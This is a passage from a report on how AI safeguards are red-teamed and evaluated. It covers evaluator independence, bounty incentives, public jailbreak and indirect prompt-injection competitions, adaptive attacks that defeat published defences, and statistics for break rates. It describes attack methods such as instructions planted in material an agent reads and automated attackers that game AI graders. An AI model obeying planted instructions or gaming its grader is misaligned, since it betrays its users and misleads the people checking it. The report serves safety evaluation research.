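- *Section 2.2* concerns control. The "system provider", meaning the developer of the system under test, must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Control by one of the developer's competitors would not break this clause.
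- *Section 2.4* concerns conflicts of interest. The evaluator must have clearly disclosed any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
- *Section 2.4(3)* applies that duty to ownership. If a competitor holds shares in the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose the stake.
- *Section 2.4(5)* asks whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or its direct competitors. It doesn't ask about a job that ended last month, a past consulting contract or a pending job offer.

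An evaluator can fail the condition in section 2.2 of AEF-1, but an evaluator with a conflict under section 2.4 can still comply by disclosing it. A statement that an evaluation "followed AEF-1" therefore does not mean that the evaluators had no conflicts, and a reader has to read the completed checklist to find out.

Bak-Coleman gives examples of each gap. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and the checklist correctly recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a report that evaluated it. Scientific journals usually look further back, and *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The example of the gap about competitors is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public shows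 that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The general wording of section 2.4 arguably already covers job talks and recent employment, since both are potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page, so readers could find out about them in that case. The simplest fix would be to add the missing questions to the checklist and have them cover several years.

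An evaluator whose report embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and more disclosure won't solve that problem. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce could therefore lose that opportunity if its first report embarrasses OpenAI. Its promise to publish OpenAI's refusals helps, because OpenAI then also has something to lose by refusing. A legal duty to admit outside testers would change the incentives further.

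Bak-Coleman (2026) objected to the forum's membership as a whole in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Many of its twelve organisations get funding from the same circle of donors, and people move between them and the AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where much of the expertise comes from the companies, and they don't show that any particular finding is wrong. But they are a reason to want assessors from outside the circle as well, such as government institutes and university groups.

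### What employees may tell an assessor

Von Arx told NPR that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots." Someone who worked on a filter knows which parts of it worry the team, and an outsider might need weeks to find those parts by trial and error.

At OpenAI, Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance, though they can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else contacts them, they must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The publication rule has some merit, since casual remarks can be wrong or out of date, but it also gives OpenAI a say over any finding for which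 an employee's word is the only evidence.

Employees had a recent reason to be careful. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the three belonged to the safety team and had allegedly passed the information to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

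A company is entitled to enforce its confidentiality rules, and an allegation doesn't establish what the three people shared or why. But an employee who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to tell an assessor something unflattering, even with permission to talk. A written list of subjects that staff can discuss without asking would reduce that fear and protect the company from careless disclosures.

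### Logs, redactions and the right to publish

Developers usually log what people type into their models, and a test record needs those logs. But a developer can distort the test by reading them while it is running. If the bakery's staff read a tester's messages on Monday night and block her favourite phrases by Tuesday morning, her failure on Tuesday shows only that the staff can react to one person they are watching, not how the chatbot would handle a stranger. A tester who knows that the developer is reading along may also hold back her best methods. The two sides can avoid both problems by giving the logs to someone who has no part in the defence and keeps them sealed until the test ends. If the claim includes live monitoring, the staff should watch the testers, but no more closely than they would watch customers. Transluce's published terms include nothing on logging.

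Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This category is much wider than the forum's letter would allow, because almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. The letter accepts redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Apollo's agreement usefully adds that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups may tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions.

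The second restriction bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has an interest in keeping unreleased products secret, and a published weakness in one might help a competitor or a thief. But Apollo argued that some of the worst risks arise with internal models, and under this restriction the public won't see those results. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on a bad result about an internal model, but nobody outside can check whether it did.

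A developer also needs time to fix a failure before the testers describe it in public, since an early report could help attackers. OpenAI's September principles allow for this, according to Constantin. The delay does little to weaken the evidence if it has a deadline and the record keeps the original failure alongside the fix. Without a deadline, a developer can postpone an embarrassing report until the model is obsolete.

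Outside testers need a way to escalate disagreements about any of this. Transluce first takes a complaint to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to OpenAI's executives and the committee. It may also approach the committee directly. This is better than appealing to the manager whose work is being tested, but everyone who can rule on the appeal belongs to OpenAI or the foundation's board. An outside arbitrator would be most useful in disputes over damaging findings.

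### Testers without an invitation

Some testers have no agreement with the developer. In the logs, a student who tries to get the ginger cake recipe out of the bakery's chatbot to see whether the recipe is safe looks the same as a thief. The bakery can close her account. If its terms of use forbid such attempts, it may sue her for breach of contract. In the United States she might also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. How these laws apply to a jailbreak is uncertain. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. The policy also may not cover someone looking for harmful answers rather than a software flaw.

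In March 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a voluntary *safe harbour* with two parts. Under the legal part, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Several developers had already made this promise for ordinary security flaws, and the group wanted it to cover unsafe model behaviour too. Under the technical part, the developer would not suspend the accounts of people doing this research, since a suspension ends a project at once, even without a lawsuit. Because a developer might call any unwelcome research bad faith, the group suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or having developers offer a transparent appeal.

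Since then, developers have expanded permission to test mainly by inviting testers, through bounties and the embedded assessments of 2026. A bounty allows attacks on the targets it names, and an embedded assessor works under a contract. Neither arrangement protects a researcher who wants to test something the developer didn't think to list. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether even Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The forum's letter calls for embedded evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and for companies to give independent researchers broader access.

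One advantage of evidence from uninvited testers is that the developer didn't choose their question. But they know less than invited testers about which model version and filters they attacked, so their findings are harder to reproduce. Some will also keep their findings to themselves if they fear a lawsuit or a ban, so a model may have a clean public reputation partly because people were afraid to report its failures.

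### How each term affects the evidence

The last column gives the published terms of the six-week pilot at OpenAI.

| Term | Weakens the evidence | Strengthens the evidence | Six-week pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Testers know less than the attacker in the claim would | Testers can examine the safeguards, and they publish any refusals | Selected models, tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
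| Timing | Testers start days before launch, or the model changes afterwards | Testers work during internal use and again on the final version | Six weeks from early December |
| Pay | A fee or a future contract depends on the findings | A fixed fee, or money from elsewhere | Unpaid; OpenAI covers computing and workspace; a fuller assessment may follow |
| Choice of staff | The developer can reject people without giving a reason | The record lists rejections and the reasons for them | OpenAI approves staff and may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts |
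| Logging of prompts | The defenders read the prompts and adjust the safeguards during the test | Someone outside the defence keeps complete logs sealed until the end | No published term |
| Redaction | The developer can request the removal of anything non-public | Short list of grounds, a time limit, and visible gaps | Intellectual property and other non-public information; assessors may say if it affected their conclusions |
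| Publication | The developer can block results | Testers publish successes and failures alike | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models; the board committee gets everything |
| Time for fixes | No deadline, or a report only on the repaired version | A fixed deadline, with the failure and the retest both on record | OpenAI sees the report before release; no published length |
| Appeal | The manager whose work is under test decides | Someone with no stake in the launch decides | OpenAI's executives and the board committee |

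## Paying attackers and letting them adapt

Even testers with good access and the right to publish may spend their time on something easier than the safeguard the developer most needs tested. Effort depends partly on pay, and developers find attackers in four main ways. Salaried experts, such as the staff of a government institute, earn the same whether or not they find anything. Private bounties admit selected applicants and pay for findings, while open competitions let anyone enter. Automated attackers are programs that generate and improve attacks, so their effort depends on computing power rather than incentives.

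### When the easy prize pays better

Suppose a freelance tester has 40 free hours and finds a bounty programme with two kinds of reward. A small break pays $200, and she can expect to find ten. A universal jailbreak of the best-defended model pays $20,000, but she puts her chance of finding one at 5%. Her expected pay is:

small breaks: 10 × $200 ÷ 40 hours = $50 an hour

universal jailbreak: 5% × $20,000 ÷ 40 hours = $25 an hour

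If she is working for the money, she will leave the hard target alone. Other testers can make the same calculation, so the programme may end with hundreds of small breaks and no universal jailbreak. The developer could then truthfully report that nobody broke its best-defended model, even though nobody had tried. The two options are worth the same to her if the prize is $40,000. At $60,000, the hard target is worth $75 an hour, so she would choose it instead.

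A real tester has further reasons to avoid the hard target. She has a 95% chance of earning nothing there, and if she needs the income, she may prefer a fairly safe $2,000. The prize may also go only to the first person who succeeds. Suppose 30 equally good testers, each with a 5% chance, go after the $60,000. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, so each has a 2.6% chance of winning. The hard target is then worth only $39 an hour, and the small breaks pay better again.

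The developer therefore needs to know how many people attacked the hard target and for how long. If nobody tried, a clean result was certain. If 30 people with a 5% chance of success each had really tried, all of them would have failed only about one time in five, so a clean result would suggest that the model was stronger than expected.

A developer can attract effort with a very large prize. It can also pay testers by the hour to work on the hard target, with a bonus for a break, or pay for partial progress. Some people will try for the reputation or out of curiosity, but the developer can't easily predict how many.

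### What bounties on hard targets have found

Anthropic ran two programmes of this kind on the first version of its constitutional classifiers, filters trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The first ran for two months through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405 of them, and an estimated 183 took part. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one.

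The number of hours behind that result is uncertain. Anthropic's announcement gives more than 3,000, while the paper's best estimate is 4,720, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's estimate comes from a survey that paid $50 per response and almost $3,000 in total, so it had fewer than 60 responses.

Participants spent 4,720 hours on the task in total, or about 26 hours each on average. Somebody who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere would have needed a nearly 9% chance of winning the full $15,000 to make those hours worthwhile. Many people evidently had other motives or were more optimistic about their chances. The result is still good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic had to improve it before it could be practical to deploy.

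The second programme was a public demonstration from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, it drew 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours on the work. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight until the sixth day, and four participants had done so by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four attacks universal and another borderline, and paid the four participants a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the winners as four teams.

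It is unclear whether the prizes led to the breaks that followed them, because participants had also had more time by then and nobody ran the same demonstration without prizes. The two programmes aren't directly comparable, because they used different questions and rules. The $55,000 averages about $15 for each hour participants spent, and 335 of the 339 participants received none of it.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the first programme while the second was running. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His criticism is fair, and it applies to the claim as well as the prize. Anthropic wanted an attack that gave reliable help at every stage of making a weapon, but someone stuck at one stage may need only one answer. A programme that pays only for a universal jailbreak also gives testers little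 reason to report anything less.

OpenAI has changed what its bounties promise for results short of a single universal jailbreak. *Testing universal jailbreaks for biorisks in ChatGPT Agent* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that cleared all ten with several different jailbreaks. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept both prizes. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) cut the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. OpenAI said only that it might grant smaller awards for partial wins "at our discretion". Testers who can't predict the size of a discretionary award may reasonably count it as zero.

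In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. By the arithmetic above, the larger reward should attract more serious attempts. But participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public will learn how many people tried and what they found only if OpenAI publishes it.

Anthropic has also kept paying for this work. It used HackerOne again to test the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI attacked various versions of them.

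### An open competition with 1.8 million attempts

UK AISI and Gray Swan offered many small prizes in a public red-teaming competition that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, the largest up to that time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors. Participants attacked 22 models set up as agents, with simulated tools for tasks such as looking up a record or buying a product. The organisers wrote 44 target behaviours that clearly violated the agents' instructions, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, about 62,000 of which succeeded.

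The organisers hid the models' names and released the behaviours in four weekly waves. Contestants immediately saw how an agent had responded and could revise their attacks. An AI judge scored each submission first, and a contestant who disagreed could appeal to experts at the institute. The rules made it easy to try again after a failure, which encouraged attackers to adapt.

Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 people from a prize pool of $171,800, which was less than $3 per break. The ten leaders took almost a third of the money. Separate prizes rewarded overall rank, finding many breaks, being first to break a particular model on a particular behaviour, and being a beginner. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the institute. The contestant in fourth place earned more than the winner ($9,262 compared with $7,332) because the other prizes together were worth more than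 the difference in prize money for rank.

The top five contestants tied at 924 unique breaks, and the organisers ranked them by speed. The tie suggests that 924 was the maximum score, and it equals 44 behaviours on each of 21 models. A contestant who has reached the maximum has no reason to look for a second way past the same safeguard, even though the developer would like to know about it.

Contestants broke every model on every behaviour. The share of chats that ended in a break ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 near the end, so it faced about 14,000 chats, while some other models faced more than 100,000. Contestants had less time to learn o3's weaknesses, but they had already spent weeks practising on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this practice may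 have inflated o3's rate.

The competition's results also support paying more for breaks of hard targets. When the researchers tried attacks from one model on the others, those that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Developers therefore learn more from a break of the most robust model than from another break of the weakest. More capable models weren't consistently harder to break, so an organiser can't identify the hard targets from their scores on capability tests.

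The researchers turned 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Most of the models, including ones that had not been in the competition, failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 queries. The researchers planned to keep the leaderboard private and refresh it from later competitions, because a developer who has seen the attacks can train a model to resist those specific attacks.

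Later contests have narrowed the task. The 2025 contestants succeeded nearly five times as often when they planted instructions in material an agent would read as when they addressed the agent directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition devoted to planted instructions, with 41 scenarios and the added condition that the attack stay hidden from the user. The UK and US institutes again took part, as did several frontier developers. Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes, nearly twice the 2025 pool.

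### Salaried experts and automated attackers

Unlike a freelancer, a salaried expert doesn't need to weigh the chance of a payout against the time an attack takes. UK AISI can tell its red team to spend a week on the hardest target, and the team gets paid even if it fails.

Government staff can also get access that no developer would give to thousands of contestants. For a test of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off some defences so the testers could examine others separately.

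The time such experts need to break a model is itself a useful measure. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute still broke every system it tested. The six hours needed for GPT-5.5 fit this pattern. Safeguards like these are a real obstacle for a casual user but only a small one for a criminal group that employs someone equally skilled. Such people are rare, and they may need years of practice before they can break a model in six hours.

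A small salaried team can look only where its members think to look, but a crowd of hundreds will include someone with an unusual idea. A developer who can afford both should use a salaried team like the institute's to make sure that someone tries the hard target, and a crowd to find what the team overlooked.

Automated attackers don't need pay or interesting work to keep searching. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips to search for universal jailbreaks before the model's release in July. OpenAI gives a figure of 200,000 hours for the model's successor, Astra. The lower figure doesn't show that Astra got less testing, because it covers only part of the searches and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI's attackers had also become more efficient.

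But an attack program is optimized for a high score. If the grader is another AI model, the program may learn to produce outputs that the grader wrongly counts as successes, instead of breaking the safeguard. A person has to check the reported successes by hand, or the developer may patch a weakness that doesn't exist.

Competitions can give people a reason to build better automated attackers. In *Security Arena*, held in March and April 2026, contestants submitted 21 attacking harnesses and 20 defending ones, all running on the same small model. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports more than 93,000 practice battles on ten scenarios, followed by 18,422 scored battles on 21 scenarios the contestants had not practised on. Each attacker had at most ten rounds to adapt. Scoring on new scenarios matters because a harness can do very well on the ten practice scenarios by memorising what works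 on them.

### What happens when the attacker goes second

Developers often test a new defence with existing attacks. They have already seen these attacks, or similar ones, but the attacks were designed without knowledge of the defence. A real attacker can study the defence first.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this order matters. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in other material, and followed each defence's original test procedure as closely as they could, but replaced the fixed attacks with adaptive ones. For each defence, they picked the attack that seemed most likely to work, used failed attempts to improve it, and ran it with plenty of computing power. They checked the successes by hand.

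Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to let almost no attacks through. Against adaptive attacks, most let through more than 90%. The share of attacks that got through rose from as little as 1% to above 95% for two defences that add instructions to the model's prompt, and from 2% to 96% for a model trained to resist hidden instructions. Of four separate filters, three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the best let through 71%. A defence that relied on a secret check failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% against one who had read how it worked.

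The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of these scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, so a developer who had used only the program would have missed nearly a third of the breaks that people found. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person did better than the program.

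The paper's findings apply only partly to a frontier product. Most of the defences were research prototypes, and the researchers generally attacked them one at a time, while a large developer combines several and also bans accounts. The researchers did get past combinations of filters, however. They deliberately ignored the resources an attack requires, so their results show whether a determined attacker can get through but very little about how much it would take. They still think filters are useful because they stop casual attackers.

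Human attackers may have lost their advantage over automated ones. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In September, OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, while four private red teams found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The automated attackers could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, and the private teams' findings counted only if the jailbroken model could still do the forbidden work well. Even so, a safety case that relied on those four teams alone would have missed the jailbreaks that the automated searches found.

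A score on old attacks is still useful for comparing versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 attacks saved from its competitions earlier that year. Given 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody revised the attacks for Astra, so an adaptive attacker would probably have a higher chance of success than 8.5%.

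### Patching and retesting

The developer adapts too. At the bakery, a tester asks the chatbot for the ginger cake recipe and gets a refusal. She works out whether the model or the filter refused, changes her approach, and repeats this until the chatbot gives her the recipe. She reports the break with a full log. The bakery reproduces it, changes the filter, and asks her to run the same attack again. Once the attack fails, someone who has never seen it should test the chatbot, because she may keep returning to the methods she knows.

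How much a tester can observe affects how fast she learns. In Anthropic's public demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. As Anthropic points out, someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find that out. A criminal without the grader's feedback would probably need longer to succeed, so a successful attack in the demonstration is less alarming than it would be without the grader. For the same reason, a failed attack is stronger evidence of safety.

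The developer also has to decide when to patch. Anthropic left its filters unchanged for the whole demonstration, so all 3,700 hours of attacks tested the same defence. OpenAI patched GPT-5.6 between rounds of testing, which improved the product before release but meant that each round tested a different version. Either approach is reasonable if the log records which version each attack targeted, so that ten hours on each of five versions are not counted as fifty hours on the last.

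After a patch, the developer needs to check whether the old attack still works and whether a new attack works. The first check, called regression testing, takes little more than running the old attack again. The second requires people or programs that are free to search for new attacks.

After the UK institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. OpenAI says that version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak found by the other outside teams working on its cyber safeguards. That is a good regression result, but it doesn't show what the institute's team would have found with another six hours.

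The institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked over long tasks such as finding software flaws and building attacks from them. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before the launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI reported much better results from the same launch. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cyber tasks when OpenAI first ran it with the safeguards on, and on none after further patches. Four private red teams had worked for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings. But the 0% is the success rate of one known attack against defences that OpenAI had strengthened after seeing it, so the institute's repeated success is better evidence about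 the next attack.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in defences trained on known attacks, which blocked those attacks but failed against new ones. Keeping some attackers separate from the people who build the defence partly addresses this problem. In one of Astra's tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training. If a model resists the program used in training but fails against the other, the developer has blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

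OpenAI prefers to rehire private red teams it knows, because they already understand its rules and don't start from nothing with each model. These teams are probably the best people for regression testing and for attacks that build on old ones. But a developer who learns what a regular team tends to try will, even without meaning to, build safeguards that are strongest against that team, so at least some of the people in the final round should be new.

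### Duplicates, hoarding and stopping early

The 62,000 breaks in the 2025 competition came from fewer than 62,000 weaknesses. The 22 models and 44 behaviours made 968 combinations, and contestants broke each one about 64 times on average. The researchers also found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked, with small changes, on several models and at least five behaviours. If a bounty pays $200 per variation, a tester can earn $2,000 by submitting ten versions of one idea, and the developer gets ten reports of the same fault.

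Paying only for the first report avoids this but discourages everyone else. It can also lead the developer to discard later reports, which help show how easy a weakness is to find. If twelve people independently find the same weakness in a week, a criminal could probably find it too, so it is more urgent than one that a single person found after a month. The developer can pay for each weakness once, perhaps with a small fee for later reports, and keep every report in the log.

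Testers may also hold back what they find. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 in April 2026 and $50,000 in July, with more than two weeks of testing left. A tester who found a universal jailbreak in May could have doubled the reward by waiting until July to report it. There is no sign that anyone did, and waiting was risky because OpenAI might have patched the weakness or another tester might have reported it first. But a developer that raises its prizes teaches testers that they can earn more by waiting. Prizes for speed and for first breaks, like those in the 2025 competition, encourage testers to report early.

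A tester may also report the weak form of an attack for a small reward and save the strong form for the next contest. Developers can discourage this by paying according to how much a finding would let an attacker do, using a scale that testers can read in advance. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. If bounty programmes adopt it, testers could estimate what a partial break is worth instead of relying on the developer's discretion.

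The last failure is stopping too soon. If Anthropic had closed its demonstration after five days, it could have reported that more than 300 people had failed to get through all eight questions, but two days later four of them had succeeded. Offering a prize only to the first person to succeed can cause the same problem mid-programme, because once somebody wins it, the others have no financial reason to continue, just when the developer has a new patch to test.

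The count of attack hours should therefore restart after each patch. Suppose an expert needs six hours to break a safeguard and the developer repairs it the next day. If new attackers then fail for four hours, the developer has learned very little, because the original safeguard also withstood the expert's first four hours of attack.

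## Measuring how well the safeguards held

When the attackers stop, somebody has to turn their log into numbers, and one log can produce very different ones. Imagine a week-long test of the bakery's chatbot, which has 20 secret recipes to protect. Five testers worked 40 hours each and together made 50 attempts on each recipe, or 1,000 in all. Fourteen attempts succeeded, seven on the ginger cake and seven on the rye loaf. The first success came after the team had put in 45 hours of work, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The bakery could report this in five ways:

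| Measure | How to calculate it | In the bakery's log | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Breaks divided by attempts | 1.4% | Someone who tries once will seldom succeed |
| Success within k attempts | Chance that at least one of k attempts on a target succeeds | About 8% for 10 attempts | An attacker who gets only k attempts will probably fail |
| Share of targets broken | Targets with at least one break, divided by all targets | 10% | Most of the secrets survived an attack of this size |
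| Time to first break | Hours of work before anything gets out | 45 hours | A quick attack will probably get nothing |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Skilled hours before one attack works on most targets | More than 200 | Reusable access takes a lot of skilled work |

The owner would probably advertise the 1.4%, but the confectioner cares only about the ginger cake, which the chatbot gave away in one attempt out of seven.

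### From one attempt to many

An attacker seldom gives up after one refusal. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For each of the two weak recipes, p is 14%, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds 78% of the time. The testers never broke the other 18, so the average ten-attempt success rate over all 20 recipes is the 8% in the table. k should be the number of attempts that the attacker named in the claim could make, which will be lower if the developer bans accounts quickly.

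The same formula gives an upper bound on the break rate when testers find no breaks. If each of n independent attempts has probability p of producing a break, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3 ÷ n, known as the *rule of three*. After 300 attempts without a break, the bound is about 1% per attempt. At any higher rate, the testers would have seen at least one break more than 95% of the time.

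At that upper bound, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeds about 86% of the time, even though all 300 test attempts failed. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts are too few to tell. To show with the same confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the bakery would need about 11,700 attempts without a success.

### Why the average isn't enough

These calculations work only if the attempts are independent and the targets are alike. Three hundred copies of one bad idea are closer to one attempt than to 300, and the targets in the bakery's log differ from one another.

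If every recipe had a 1.4% chance of getting out on each attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts on one recipe would succeed about 76% of the time. But if one recipe in ten gets out on 14% of attempts and the rest never do, the average is still 1.4%, and an attacker who picks a recipe at random succeeds only about 10% of the time, because extra attempts don't help with the other nine. As long as attackers don't improve with practice, differences between recipes can only lower the success rate below an estimate that assumes equal odds. An adaptive attacker does improve, which raises the rate again.

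Real results show this unevenness. VentureBeat reported that when Gray Swan tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a coding agent, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If all the targets had been equally hard to break, the formula would have given 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. More than a third of the targets were still unbroken after a hundred attempts, even though the attacking program learned from its failures.

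Extending a published figure to a larger attack is therefore risky. Gray Swan's saved attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts per scenario. That chance rises to 45% within 100 attempts if the scenarios are equally hard, but stays near 8.5% if all the breaks come from a few very weak scenarios. Readers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without the results for each scenario.

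The sample for each target is small. The bakery made only 50 attempts on each recipe that did not leak, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on each one's chance of leaking per attempt. A recipe with a 6% chance would almost certainly leak within 100 attempts. Statistical models can partly solve this problem by using results from similar targets to improve each estimate. The AI Security Institute has released a tool for this, HiBayES, and also optstop, which keeps a test running where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

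### Reading the public figures

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is the largest public source of such numbers. It gives the chance of a break within one attempt for 54 models, using both single messages and longer conversations as attacks. In mid-November 2026 the newest results were:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
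| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures are good for comparing models but much less useful for estimating what a persistent attacker could do. Astra's 1.4% in chemistry is the same average as the bakery's, so the chance of success over 100 attempts could be 76%, 10%, or even less, depending on how the breaks are spread.

The break rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27, an attempt was a single message, and 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages produced a break. The rates from the 2025 competition (1.47% to 6.49%) were shares of whole chats. If a break typically takes a ten-message conversation, the rate per message is about ten times lower than the rate per chat.

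The contest's 2.8% doesn't describe a typical contestant either. If every message had a 2.8% chance of producing a break, 94% of contestants would have had one within 100 messages. Contestants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 got any break. Skill, effort or both must have varied widely, so safety cases about novices and experts would need different figures from the same contest. The rate also varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

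OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes 95% confidence intervals, which show how much a rate might change with a different sample of similar prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber attacks in a fixed set (interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and the smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% (83.8% to 90.5%). Chance could explain that gap, but not the one in high-risk biology, where Astra refused 97.3% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. However, OpenAI points out that the attacks were designed to break earlier models, so Sol's score partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. The intervals also don't account for kinds of attack that are missing from the set.

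The choice of forbidden requests also affects the break rate. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built a set of unambiguously harmful questions and found that attacks were less successful at getting harmful answers to these than to the questions in older sets. A developer could therefore lower its reported break rate without changing the model, by replacing borderline requests with blatant ones.

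### Counting expert hours

The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of how well safeguards hold against a skilled person who may spend all afternoon preparing one message. For such attackers, the time that UK AISI's experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a more useful measure.

The AI Security Institute limits its best-known finding, the 40-fold rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, to certain categories of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* omits this limit and describes a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The limit matters because, according to Davies, one model held out for about five hours against requests for biological misuse but only about ten minutes against requests for other kinds of harm. He attributes the large gains to developers' targeted investment, for example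 in separate filters, rather than to the models' greater capability.

The later results are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 was for cyber requests, and by then the institute's team had more experience and better tools. If attackers and safeguards improve at the same pace, the number of hours stays the same even though the safeguards are stronger.

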